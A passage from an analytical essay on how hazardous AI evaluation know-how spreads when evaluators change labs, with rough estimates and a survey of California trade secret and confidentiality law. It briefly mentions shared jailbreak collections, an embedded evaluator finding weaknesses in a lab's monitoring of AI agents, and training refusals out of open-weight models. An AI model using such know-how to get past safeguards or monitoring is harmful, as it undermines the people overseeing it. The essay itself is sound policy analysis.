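Searching the evaluator's laptop on the last day would therefore stop the scaffold from leaving but miss nearly everything else. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. Their workshop participants thought that some of the most important ideas in AI could have leaked in a casual conversation at a party.

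### Without the old team and tools

A sceptic might say, with some evidence, that the evaluator was good at the job only because of A's colleagues, software and models. Eden and colleagues cite work by Linda Argote and Paul Ingram, who argued that an organisation's knowledge lies in how its people, tasks and tools are combined. Knowledge transfers well only if what moves fits its new surroundings, and Argote and Ingram thought these combinations were harder to move than the people in them. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese terrorist group, lost much of its skill when it moved its weapons work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji, even though it was still the same group.

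Evaluators face a version of this problem, since tricks and scaffolds tuned to A's models may not suit B's. But frontier laboratories are far more alike than a Tokyo laboratory and a compound on Mount Fuji. They run similar tests and have plenty of computing power, and their staff read the same papers. B's staff can also understand the newcomer's suggestions and try them the same day. The RAND researchers similarly point out that a stolen training method is of little direct use to a thief without the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, though the thief could sell it to someone who has them.

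The objection is therefore strong for a small criminal group but weak for another frontier laboratory such as B, which can use almost anything the evaluator knows, though it likely knows much of it already. The objection is weaker still if B hires several of A's evaluators at once, because they bring part of the old team with them.

### Agents that build their own scaffolds

Personal skill may also matter less if AI agents take over the work. Something similar happened earlier in weapons design. At Los Alamos, groups of people did the arithmetic with mechanical calculators, but later designers could buy a computer to do it. MacKenzie calls such tools "black boxes" because the user doesn't need to know how they work.

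Iraq bought a great deal of specialised equipment for its nuclear programme, but according to Mackenzie and Spinardi, its staff still needed time to learn to use it well and had not solved all the problems of designing a weapon by the time Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. In a summary of an interview with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, George Mason University (2024) applies the same argument to AI, saying that new tools create new problems that people need new expertise to solve.

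That argument is less convincing for evaluation software than for a laboratory full of microbes. A furnace is useless without someone who knows how to operate it, but an AI agent can write a scaffold, run the test, read the failures and try again overnight. If its first fifty ideas are bad, B loses only some computing time. This would reduce the value of A's scaffold, since B's agents could build a decent one without help, and of the one-sentence trick, which they might well find by trial and error.

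A researcher's judgement would probably stay useful for longer. Suppose B's agents report that they tried 400 changes and could not get the model to break into the network. B then has to decide whether the model lacks the ability or the agents failed to bring it out. Evaluators already face this question when a model scores low. Someone who has seen both kinds of failure would still be useful, at least until agents can answer the question better than people do.

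The remembered result could even become more valuable. If searching takes few resources, the main decision is how long to continue, and an evaluator from A who knows that A's model succeeded can tell B to keep searching. B would then be hiring the evaluator more for facts the evaluator could reveal on the first day than for skill that takes months to pass on.

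## How much hazardous evaluation know-how travels this way

Nobody has measured how much hazardous evaluation know-how passes between laboratories when people change jobs. Researchers can count the moves, but they have no record of what people tell their new colleagues. Li and colleagues assume that AI workers take tacit knowledge to their next employer, but they measured the value of companies. When a firm became more central to the network of AI job moves by one standard deviation, it was worth about 2.3% more the next year, after controlling for its assets and workforce size. The transfer of know-how could explain that increase, but so could anything that attracts both recruits and investors.

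Most of the inputs to a rough calculation are guesses, so the total means little, but the calculation can still show which guess affects the total most.

### A rough estimate

Items transferred per year = evaluation staff who join a rival × hazardous confidential items each knows × share still unknown to the new employer × chance that the newcomer passes an item on and the employer uses it

An item here is one hazardous piece of confidential know-how, such as a single solution from a biology answer key.

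Suppose 12 evaluators across the industry join a rival in a year. Three or four laboratories with 40 evaluators each would lose about that many at the departure rates estimated from the flow data. Suppose also that each evaluator knows five items, that the new employer is still unaware of 30% of them, and that a quarter of those get passed on and used. Then:

12 × 5 × 0.3 × 0.25 = 4.5 items a year

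All four numbers are illustrative. The table gives a low and a high value for each, and the result of changing that input alone.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Items a year if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators who join a rival | 6 | 12 | 24 | 2.25 to 9 |
| Hazardous items each knows | 1 | 5 | 20 | 0.9 to 18 |
| Share still unknown | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.5 to 9 |
| Chance of passing on and use | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.9 to 9 |

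The result ranges from 0.03 items a year (one in about 33 years) with every input low to 144 a year with every input high.

The number of hazardous items each evaluator knows matters most, and it has the widest range because evaluators' jobs differ so much. Someone who maintains the software for cyber tests may know one method worth stealing, while someone who wrote a biology task set may remember twenty solutions.

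The average can also mislead. If 11 of the 12 evaluators know one item each and the other knows 49, the average is still five, but the amount of know-how that travels depends mostly on where that one person goes. In most years, perhaps nobody like that moves.

The chance of passing an item on is also hard to guess, because a scrupulous evaluator may never mention a confidential result but still act on it. The formula overcounts when several people leave one team for the same rival, because they know many of the same things.

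California's ban causes only part of this movement. If it causes one in ten of the moves to rivals, as the Hawaiian study would suggest, it accounts for 0.45 items a year in the central case, or about one every two years. This figure excludes know-how that a noncompete would only have delayed.

### Two and a half months of foresight

The best available basis for the "still unknown" share is a guess by Buck in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI*, a May 2026 post for Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Buck compared having a job at a frontier laboratory, with access to its private information, to having a crystal ball that shows what Buck would otherwise learn some months later. Buck's median guess was that the ball would have to see 2.5 months ahead to be as useful as the job for making AI go well.

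The post's answer rests on judgement and on conversations with laboratory staff, whose median view was similar. Buck would like someone to run a proper survey. The post ranks three kinds of inside knowledge. Safety work comes first, including how companies train their models to behave and how they prevent misuse, followed by knowledge of what models can do and then algorithms.

Evaluators' unpublished results belong mostly to the second kind, and laboratories have sometimes kept them private for much longer than 2.5 months. OpenAI finished the main training run for GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for ten months. An evaluator who left OpenAI halfway through those ten months could have told a rival that training a model to reason at length worked very well.

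Buck thinks such long silences have become rarer because competition pushes companies to release models soon after testing them. Anthropic published evaluation results for its unreleased Mythos model one month after it began using the model internally.

To turn 2.5 months into a share, suppose an evaluator learns hazardous items at a steady rate and a rival finds out about each one by other means 2.5 months later. If the evaluator leaves with eight months' worth of useful items, the rival is still unaware of those from the last 2.5 months:

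2.5 ÷ 8 ≈ 0.31

This is the source of the 0.3 in the estimate. The share falls to 0.21 with a year's worth of items and rises to 0.63 with four months' worth.

The conversion is crude because Buck was valuing information that helps with safety, and some of the most hazardous information may never become public. A laboratory has a commercial reason to announce that its model is good at programming, but no such reason to publish the answers to a biology test. For those answers, the share could be close to 1, unless the rival has worked out its own answers.

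Private knowledge of cyberattack results may be worth much less. The British government's testers found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as capable of cyberattacks as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete a long simulated attack on a company network, though the network had no active defences. Willison (2026), in *Our evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cyber capabilities*, noted on April 30 that GPT-5.5 was generally available, while Mythos was not. By then, an evaluator's private knowledge that a model could complete such an attack was worth very little.

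A remembered result can also become outdated. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated network called Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, after every earlier model had failed. Someone who had left with the older result might have told a new employer that models still couldn't complete the task.

Buck is "not very sure" about the 2.5 months and gives several reasons for caution. Laboratories limit what each employee can see, so a technical employee probably closes more than half, but not all, of the gap between a well-connected outsider and the chief executive. Insiders are also sometimes surprised by their own products, as OpenAI's staff were by the public reaction to ChatGPT. Buck compares insiders with an outsider who hears a lot of gossip. A rival laboratory hears gossip too and can run experiments on its own frontier models,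 so it may be less than 2.5 months behind.

The lead will probably shrink for a while as companies release models faster, but Buck expects it could later grow. If one company pulls ahead because its AI systems speed up its research, it will be under less pressure to release its best model. Its staff would then know about abilities nobody outside had seen, and gossip might stop. Each month of foresight would also cover more progress. If a rival took six months to catch up on each item, the unknown share for someone with eight months' worth of items would be 0.75, and the central estimate would rise from 4.5 items a year to about 11.

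### Other routes between laboratories

A new employee is only one of several ways for a laboratory to learn what a rival knows.

| Route | What it mostly carries | Who receives it | Who decides what passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hire | Memory and skill | One rival | The person who moves |
| Papers and system cards | Selected results and methods | Everyone | The laboratory |
| Outside evaluators | Results and internal practices | The evaluators' organisation | The laboratory, though evaluators may overhear more |
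| Shared contractors | Training data and instructions | The contractor, and anyone who breaks in | The laboratory, until a breach |
| Frontier Model Forum | Weaknesses, threats and worrying abilities | Other member companies | The laboratory |
| Gossip | Single facts and hints | Friends at other companies | Whoever is talking |

Publication reaches the most people, including criminals, so laboratories filter it heavily. The law also discourages publication in biology and chemistry. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers who study how AI could help with weapons, or publish the results, may accidentally break national security laws or weapons treaties. Many therefore test models on similar but harmless tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria. The most hazardous items are probably the least likely to appear in a system card.

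Company policies also leave plenty of discretion. In one safety framework that Stelling and colleagues reviewed, the company aims to share relevant information with governments if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but it does not commit to publishing its evaluation reports.

Outside testers publish some evaluation results once a model is on sale. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has 78 reports on models from different developers, covering how often the models help with chemical or biological misuse and how often they cheat on tasks. The company publishes every result but keeps the test questions private. A laboratory can therefore compare a rival's released models with its own without hiring anyone, and the main advantage of a new hire from that rival is knowing about models that are not yet public.

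Outside evaluators may know more about the industry as a whole than any laboratory's own staff. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR has a strong reason not to share one company's information with another, since its work depends on good relations with all of them. For this report, it let companies redact their own information from the public version or drop out without an announcement.

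Laboratories have begun to let evaluators inside their offices as well. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving them employee-like access to systems, staff and documents. In the first such assessment, one METR evaluator spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. An embedded evaluator could pick up tacit knowledge, such as how engineers improve an agent's performance, and could overhear conversations unrelated to the assessment.

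Even so, Charnock and colleagues think that under strict enough restrictions these evaluators might leak less than employees, who can go straight to a competitor. They suggest supervision, company-owned devices and a cooling-off period before an evaluator may join a rival. They model the cooling-off period on the one-year restriction that a federal statute places on some senior American bank examiners, but a similar promise in a private contract might be hard to enforce in California.

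Laboratory staff also move to outside evaluation organisations. Benton (2026) announced a move from Anthropic to METR in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*. A noncompete limited to competitors might not have stopped this move, because METR evaluates frontier models but doesn't sell them. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), letting such organisations see more of a company's internal methods and results helps them check its claims but increases the security risk.

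A breach at one contractor, Mercor, showed how exposed the laboratories are. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for customers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that hackers had broken into the company and, according to unconfirmed accounts, had stolen customer datasets and details of secret projects. *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that Meta suspended its work with Mercor and that OpenAI investigated. The information at risk may have included how several companies select and label their data.

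There is no sign that the hackers got dangerous capability evaluations from Mercor. But if they took the roughly four terabytes they claimed, they got far more from one break-in than any departing employee could memorise. They also tried to auction the data, so it could have gone to anyone.

Laboratories share some of this know-how deliberately. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to tell one another about flaws in their models, threats to those models, and "capabilities of concern", such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses of the shared information, all limited to safety and security. For example,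 a member may use what it learns to improve its evaluations, but only to identify and reduce risks.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have shared collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. They have also used the agreement to develop datasets for evaluating how models handle requests with both harmless and harmful uses. The Forum plans to include other frontier companies and to share tools too hazardous to publish. It says the first year led to real safety improvements but gives few details, so outsiders can't tell how much the members hold back.

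Three of the members are also working together more closely. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said its safety partnerships with Google DeepMind and Anthropic had been active for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). The three companies hope to launch a standards body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 (The Information, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*).

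Gossip requires no agreement. Buck often hears about one AI company from friends at another, and says researchers occasionally volunteer what seem to be important commercial secrets. OpenAI reportedly even assumed, wrongly, that its competitors already knew about the training method behind its reasoning models. People can easily pass on a short, interesting fact such as "their model got into the network" through gossip, but it is a poor way to share a scaffold or a sense of when a low score looks wrong.

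Hiring is therefore probably not the main way hazardous facts move between Forum members. In the central estimate, evaluators who change jobs pass on a total of 4.5 hazardous items a year, and a single collection of jailbreaks may contain more than that. Unlike sharing through the Forum, hiring transfers judgement and can reach companies that get nothing through the Forum.

### Who the new employer is

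A careful rival laboratory already has a preparedness team, secure computers and rules about who may see the results. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broad set of evaluations and its work with outside testers. If an evaluator from Anthropic told OpenAI's testers about a better way to elicit hacking ability, the most likely result would be a higher score in a Capabilities Report and tighter safeguards. Letting another group of people know the method carries some danger, but they handle similar material every day.

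The same index gives failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The grades cover safety as a whole, so they don't show how a company would use a new hire's knowledge. A newly hired evaluator might set up a company's first serious biology tests. But if nobody has the authority to delay a release because of a bad result, the tests may change nothing, while the product team can still use the evaluator's methods for getting more out of the model.

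A start-up that cares a great deal about safety may still be a risky place for secrets. With 15 people in one room, it can't easily limit who knows what, and it may have no security staff. But it may also have no model powerful enough for the know-how to matter. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, argues that copying the leaders' ideas probably can't make up for having a tenth of their computing power. A good scaffold is an exception, because a start-up can use it with a rented model.

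Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download the model and train away its refusals. A new hire could do more good or more harm at these developers than elsewhere. A good evaluation before release is especially valuable because the developer can't withdraw the model afterwards. But if the new hire's methods make the model better at cyberattacks, every user permanently gets that improvement.

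Many of these developers are Chinese, and they can also catch up through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI thinks distillation could cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability several-fold, although the evidence is patchy. That would improve their models' general ability far more than one evaluator's memory could. They may also struggle to recruit evaluators, since early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

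Employees who change jobs will rarely go to work for a malicious actor. Someone willing to sell attack methods to criminals can do so without changing jobs, and a noncompete would not stop them. The more realistic danger is indirect, because each new organisation that holds a hazardous item gives thieves another place to steal it from.

If one in ten of the 4.5 items that move each year goes to a company that handles it badly, that makes 0.45 items a year. If California's ban causes a tenth of those transfers, it adds 0.045 items a year, or about one every 22 years. With every input in the first table set high, the same calculation gives 1.4 items a year. In either case, harm would result only if someone then misused the item.

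### Better tests or stronger attacks

*Better tests.* Evaluations of dangerous capabilities are still immature. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests can't generally rule out a harmful ability, and describes some of the research on assessing such abilities as an "area of mutual interest". On this view, a laboratory that underestimates its model endangers everyone, and a newcomer who notices a weak test does a public service. The Hugging Face breach, which followed such an underestimate, supports this view.

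A laboratory can improve its tests without hiring from a rival by reading the published guidance, paying an outside evaluator or asking other members of the Forum. The companies with the weakest tests may be the least interested in hiring someone to improve them. In the best-known hire, the researcher Dylan Scandinaro moved from Anthropic to OpenAI, which already had a detailed framework. OpenAI had moved into first place for risk assessment by July, five months after the hire, but nothing published connects the two.

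Still, no document passed through the Forum is likely to replace an experienced evaluator's judgement about whether a surprising score is real.

The skills used to evaluate a model can also make it more dangerous. The *Singapore Consensus* warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous abilities, rather than just testing for them, could be sensitive to share. News of a result can also start a race, much as Britain's bomb test encouraged France. Epoch AI describes the same effect in AI, where several laboratories produced reasoning models within months of o1's release, some with several times less training compute. An evaluator who told a rival about o1 while it was still secret could have started that race earlier.

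But the other laboratories caught up after a public release, from which they would have learned about the ability anyway. According to The Decoder, the British testers see cyberattack ability as increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. If so, a rival will usually reach the same level without anyone's confidential methods. A tip might bring that forward by a couple of months, if Buck's guess is about right. During those months, two companies would have the new ability instead of one, and defenders would have less time to repair their systems.

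This reply is much less convincing for biology. General progress may make a model better at answering questions about microbes, but it doesn't give the model the private solutions that experts collected for an answer key. Governments classify much of the relevant data, and researchers avoid the most realistic experiments, so outsiders have little chance of showing whether such solutions have already helped anyone.

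Most moves between Forum members probably do more good than harm. The new employer can already get many of the hazardous facts by agreement, and much of what the evaluator adds is the ability to spot a misleading score. A move could easily do more harm than good if a biology specialist joins a developer that has weak safeguards or releases its weights openly. California's ban protects such moves as much as any other, but they are probably a small minority, given how many of the people who left Google DeepMind went to other Forum members.

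## Confidentiality agreements, access limits and trade secret suits

In California, laboratory A can't stop its biology evaluator from joining a developer with weak safeguards, but it can forbid the evaluator to reveal the answer key and sue if the evaluator does. It can also arrange its work so that fewer people see the key.

### What a confidentiality clause can cover

California courts refuse to enforce noncompetes but have long enforced confidentiality agreements. Hecht and Koorn's *The (Less-Than-Golden) State of Confidentiality Provisions in California* cites a 1987 decision holding that agreements designed to protect an employer's proprietary information do not violate section 16600, the state's noncompete ban.

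A confidentiality clause works best for information that A can identify, such as a score, a set of test questions or a piece of code. It can't cover the general skill and experience the evaluator gained at A. In *Hooked Media v. Apple* (2020), a start-up sued Apple after some of its engineers went to work there. Some evidence suggested that the engineers had used what they learned at the start-up to build a product for Apple. According to Proskauer, the court held that this was not misappropriation, the legal term for wrongly acquiring, disclosing or using a trade secret. An evaluator who spots a broken test at B after seeing dozens of them at A is using past experience in much the same way.

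Trade secret law gives A some protection even if the evaluator signed nothing. If a fact is confidential but not a trade secret, however, the clause may be A's only ground for a lawsuit. California's trade secret statute displaces most other civil claims about taken information, even if the information turns out not to be a trade secret, but it does not displace contract claims. In *FormFactor, Inc. v. Micro-Probe, Inc.* (2012), the US District Court for the Northern District of California applied the displacement rule against a company that could not show any confidentiality agreement with the executive it was suing.

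A might therefore want its clause to cover as much as possible, but *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020) shows why that is risky. Richard Brown had to sign a confidentiality agreement to work for TGS, which traded shares using a heavily computerised method called statistical arbitrage. He later claimed unpaid bonuses. TGS replied that he had broken the agreement and should give back some of his pay, according to the National Law Review. Littler's *Rare Occurrence California Court Overturns Arbitrator's Award* explains that Brown had attached information about TGS's profits and bonus calculations to a court filing. An arbitrator, deciding the dispute in place of a judge, found that Brown had broken the agreement.

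The California Court of Appeal reversed that decision. The agreement defined confidential information to include anything "used or usable in" the company's business, and defined the business to include securities trading and research in general. Read literally, it would have kept Brown from using almost any of his trading knowledge in another job. The arbitrator had declined to rule on whether the clauses were legal because he could not foresee what Brown would do next. The court held that he should have judged the wording itself. According to *California Court of Appeal Extends the Reach of Section 16600* (2020), the court found that the clauses worked as a noncompete and had been void from the start. A laboratory that defines confidential information this broadly could lose its contractual protection even for an evaluation score that a narrower clause would have covered.

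The court did say that a properly drafted agreement that preserves the employee's right to compete would be lawful. Judges have since disagreed about what that means. Hecht and Koorn describe a 2024 decision that struck down a ban on using any information about a company's customers because the ban seemed to make competing impossible. In *3D Systems v. Wynne* (2025), a federal judge went further and appeared to hold that an employer may protect only trade secrets in this way. But in *Olson v. World Financial Group* (2025), another federal judge upheld a broad clause that did not stop the employee from working.

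If other courts follow *3D Systems*, A's clause would protect an unpublished score only if the score were a trade secret. Many scores would probably qualify, since knowing them could save a rival weeks of testing. A dangerous fact with little commercial value is less clearly a trade secret, because trade secret law protects information for its value to competitors, not for the harm it could do.

### Inevitable disclosure

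A confidentiality clause doesn't stop the evaluator from attending B's meetings. In other states, employers have asked judges to impose such a restriction by arguing that the new job would make disclosure inevitable.

The doctrine of inevitable disclosure became famous through *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995). William Redmond ran PepsiCo's business in California and knew its prices and its plans for the coming year. He accepted a job at Quaker, which sold the rival drinks Gatorade and Snapple. He had signed a confidentiality agreement and no noncompete, but a federal appeals court in Chicago upheld an order that kept him out of the new job for about five months. The judges thought he could hardly work on Quaker's campaign without relying on what he knew of PepsiCo's. They also considered that he had misled PepsiCo about the offer.

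That reasoning would apply to many evaluators. For example, an evaluator who knows that A's model broke into the test network can't disregard that knowledge when B asks how long to keep testing its own model.

California rejected the inevitable disclosure doctrine in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), a case about a sales executive who moved between lock manufacturers. IPWatchdog's *When Trade Secret Claims Become Non-Competes by Another Name* quotes the Court of Appeal's objection that an order based on the doctrine would restrict employment itself as well as the use of secrets. Such an order would in effect impose a noncompete that the employee never signed.

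A laboratory can't get around California's noncompete ban by suing under federal law. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets companies sue in federal court over stolen trade secrets, and a judge can issue an injunction to prevent a threatened theft. But the injunction cannot stop someone from taking a job, and any conditions it places on the job must be based on evidence of threatened misappropriation "and not merely on the information the person knows". It also cannot conflict with a state law that prohibits restraints on lawful work, such as California's.

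FormFactor, which makes equipment for testing computer chips, tried a different argument after David Browne, one of its vice presidents, left for its competitor Micro-Probe in 2010. Browne had last backed up company files to a drive at home while he was negotiating for the new job. But FormFactor had allowed him to make backups and work from home, and nobody asked about the files at his 15-to-20-minute exit interview. The only item from FormFactor's list of secrets that a forensic examiner traced to Micro-Probe was a generic spreadsheet for scoring competitors.

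FormFactor had no evidence that Browne had used the files, so it hired a clinical psychologist, who gave the opinion that, neurologically, he could not help using FormFactor's information in such a similar job. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found this irrelevant and treated the wider argument as inevitable disclosure under another name. The psychologist's account of memory is not obviously wrong, since an experienced evaluator can't switch off their judgement either, but FormFactor had to prove that Browne used or disclosed a particular secret. He had admitted to using "knowledge obtained from FormFactor", as well as from other places, but the judge thought this phrase was too broad to mean much.

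FormFactor also struggled to identify its secrets. Its first list was 635 pages long and named more than 13,000 files. According to the defendants, these included Browne's music and family photographs. The final list still had about 4,500 files, and FormFactor's technology chief could not tell from many of the entries what secret the company was claiming. The company pointed to the $50 million a year it spent on research, but the judge saw no link between that figure and the value of any particular file. A laboratory would similarly have to show why a particular evaluation result is valuable, and its total spending on AI research would not be enough to show this.

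Under California's statute, a company must describe its secrets with reasonable particularity before it can demand evidence from the other side. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) explains that, after a Ninth Circuit decision in August 2025, a company suing under the federal act can often wait until later in the case to do so. A laboratory with a hazardous secret might have an extra reason to prefer the federal route, because every description gives more people access to the secret. Judges can limit who reads the filings, but the laboratory would still have to explain the secret to the other side's lawyers and probably to their experts.

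### xAI v. OpenAI

Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* think AI companies are turning to trade secret suits because they compete fiercely for engineers and have few other ways to protect their technology. Elon Musk's xAI pursued such a suit against OpenAI in 2025 and 2026. The case was about code and training methods, but its reasoning would apply equally to an evaluator.

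In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that he had admitted stealing secrets about its Grok models to take to OpenAI. Li has denied wrongdoing. In September xAI separately sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching staff and encouraging them to steal secrets. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that xAI had not alleged that OpenAI received or used any secret, and that the claim depended on the doctrine of inevitable disclosure.

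A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides whether the conduct they describe would be illegal. On February 24, 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the conduct xAI alleged against OpenAI would not be. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), xAI had shown only that eight of its employees left for OpenAI at around the same time, and had not pointed to any misconduct by OpenAI.

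One of the employees had allegedly copied xAI's source code about a month before starting at OpenAI. Lin held that even this did not support an inference that he used the code there. As Chambers reports, she reasoned that possessing a secret is not the same as misappropriating it. Otherwise, a company could be sued whenever a new hire had taken files from a previous employer without the company's knowledge, even if nobody used them.

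Lin gave xAI three weeks to improve its complaint. xAI asked for six months so it could investigate, which OpenAI called an attempt to "bully" former employees, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). Lin refused, reasoning that xAI should have investigated before it sued.

The new complaint, filed in March, focused on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. According to The Next Web's *Musk’s trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026), xAI alleged that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results, and that its ChatGPT update could not compete with Grok 4 on complex reasoning. xAI argued that OpenAI therefore wanted secrets that Li knew.

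On June 15, 2026, Lin dismissed the case again, this time permanently. She wrote that xAI was treating a question about a candidate's past work as encouragement to reveal trade secrets. If such a question were enough, any employer could be liable for asking about someone's last job. xAI had also failed to show that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed anything confidential. OpenAI says that Li never worked for the company and that it never acquired xAI's secrets. The separate suit against Li was still active in June.

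The judge decided that OpenAI was not liable for what xAI alleged, without having to decide whether Li's presentation contained secrets. Similarly, B could ask A's evaluator in an interview how they test models for cyberattack ability. If the evaluator mentioned an unpublished score while answering, A might have a claim against the evaluator. Under Lin's reasoning, A's claim against B would be much weaker, unless B had asked for the score or knowingly used it.

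Suing on suspicion can also be expensive. Under California's trade secret statute, a court can make a company that brings a baseless claim in bad faith pay the other side's legal fees. IPWatchdog reports that the thermal imaging company FLIR had to pay about $1.64 million after it sued two former officers who were planning a rival business but had no product, staff, funding or customers. The electrical contractor SASCO lost a bid to a competitor that had hired some of its former employees. It sued without checking whether they had taken anything, and had to pay about $485,000. The court called its theory speculation. A large laboratory could afford these sums, but they are a reason not to sue every time an experienced evaluator leaves.

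### Copied files

California courts intervene when a company can show what a departing employee did. In *Mattson Technology v. Applied Materials* (2023), an engineer had emailed himself documents marked confidential before leaving Applied Materials for Mattson, a rival maker of chip equipment. He made false statements in two exit interviews and deleted emails after the lawsuit began. There was also evidence that 17 departing employees had wiped their company phones. The Court of Appeal upheld a preliminary injunction (an order that applies until the case is decided) against the engineer and Mattson.

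In another case from IPWatchdog's survey, an employee put files in a folder called "Good Stuff", carried them out on a thumb drive and loaded them onto his new employer's computer. A jury found him and the new employer liable. The court upheld a permanent injunction even though the old employer had not proved any financial loss.

Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026 over confidential information about Apple's unreleased hardware. *OpenAI fires back at Apple with trade secrets countersuit* (Hines, 2026) reports that Apple accused former employees of emailing themselves internal information before they left. OpenAI and the two former Apple employees named in the suit deny the allegations. OpenAI countersued on November 27, alleging that a man who worked at OpenAI for six months took confidential documents and presented OpenAI's plans to Apple after Apple rehired him. Apple denies this.

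Neither Apple nor OpenAI had won by late 2026. Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026) reports that Apple wants a preliminary injunction and that a trial is set for July 19, 2027. Apple's spokesperson said the court had already ordered OpenAI to stop using Apple's confidential information. OpenAI accuses Apple of encouraging staff to use personal devices and accounts for work, then making it hard to separate personal from work material when they leave. If that is true, even a careful employee could leave with company files by accident.

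These measures are of limited help with know-how that an evaluator remembers. The case in *Mattson* depended on emails, lies and wiped phones, but an evaluator who tells a colleague about an unpublished result over lunch may leave no evidence. A trade secret suit therefore works much better against someone who copies a scaffold or an answer key than against someone who remembers three solutions from the key, though the second person may be just as dangerous.

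Even if its case had survived, xAI would have had to prove that OpenAI used what the employees took. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* predicts that this will be one of the hardest questions in such cases. Proving use could be even harder for evaluation results. If B's team had planned to give up after 200 failed attempts at the network test but continued to 400 because of something the newcomer said, its records would show only that the team had been thorough.

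### Two clauses for one evaluator

Suppose A wants its evaluator to sign something more useful than a general promise of secrecy. It might name the result that worries it most:

> The Employee will not disclose the result in Evaluation Report 212 outside the Company, or use it in other work, until the Company publishes it. The result consists of the fact that the model code-named Heron completed the Northgate network test, along with its score and token limit. This clause does not restrict any report that the law protects.

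Alternatively, A might try to cover everything the evaluator knows about getting results out of models:

> After leaving, the Employee will not disclose or use elicitation methods, meaning any prompt, tool, scaffold or training technique used or usable to bring out the abilities of an AI model.

A California court would probably enforce the clause about Heron. The clause identifies one fact, ends when A publishes it, and leaves the evaluator free to test models for anyone. It would probably also be enforceable under the stricter view in *3D Systems* if A had kept the result secret and could explain its value. The ban on "use in other work" is the weakest part, since the evaluator can't forget that Heron succeeded. But A could fairly object if the evaluator used that fact to persuade B to extend its tests.

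The clause about elicitation methods would probably be void. Its definition is much like the one in *Brown*, and it would cover step-by-step prompting, which every evaluator uses. Nobody could run a dangerous capability evaluation at B without breaking it. A could improve the clause by limiting it to a list of confidential scripts and training procedures. Courts might also accept a general ban on disclosing A's confidential methods, since the judge in *Olson* accepted broad wording. But A would then have to show which methods were its own, and METR and the AI Security Institute have already published many such methods.

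A would hardly need to investigate to detect a breach of the elicitation clause, because B's job advertisement would describe it. A breach of the Heron clause would be harder to detect, because it could be a single sentence in a private conversation. A would probably find out only if the score appeared in the press, someone at B reported the conversation, or the evaluator put the score in a message that later came out in a lawsuit.

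A company can trace leaks with a canary trap, giving different people slightly different false details and waiting to see which version gets out. RAND's researchers include this among the measures for protecting AI know-how from capable governments, but it is a poor fit for evaluation results. If A told half its staff that Heron needed 20 million tokens and the other half that it needed 30 million, some of them would make safety decisions based on a false number. The trap also fails if the evaluator passes on only the fact that Heron succeeded.

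The Heron clause may still be worth having because most people try to keep their promises. Naming the secret could also prevent an accidental leak by someone who doesn't realise how much they know. FormFactor, by contrast, reminded Browne of his duties only in a letter two weeks after he left.

B can also help protect A's secrets. When Browne accepted the job at Micro-Probe, he promised not to use his former employer's confidential information. B could ask new hires for the same promise and tell its interviewers not to ask about unreleased models. These steps would also protect B from lawsuits.

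### Reports about danger

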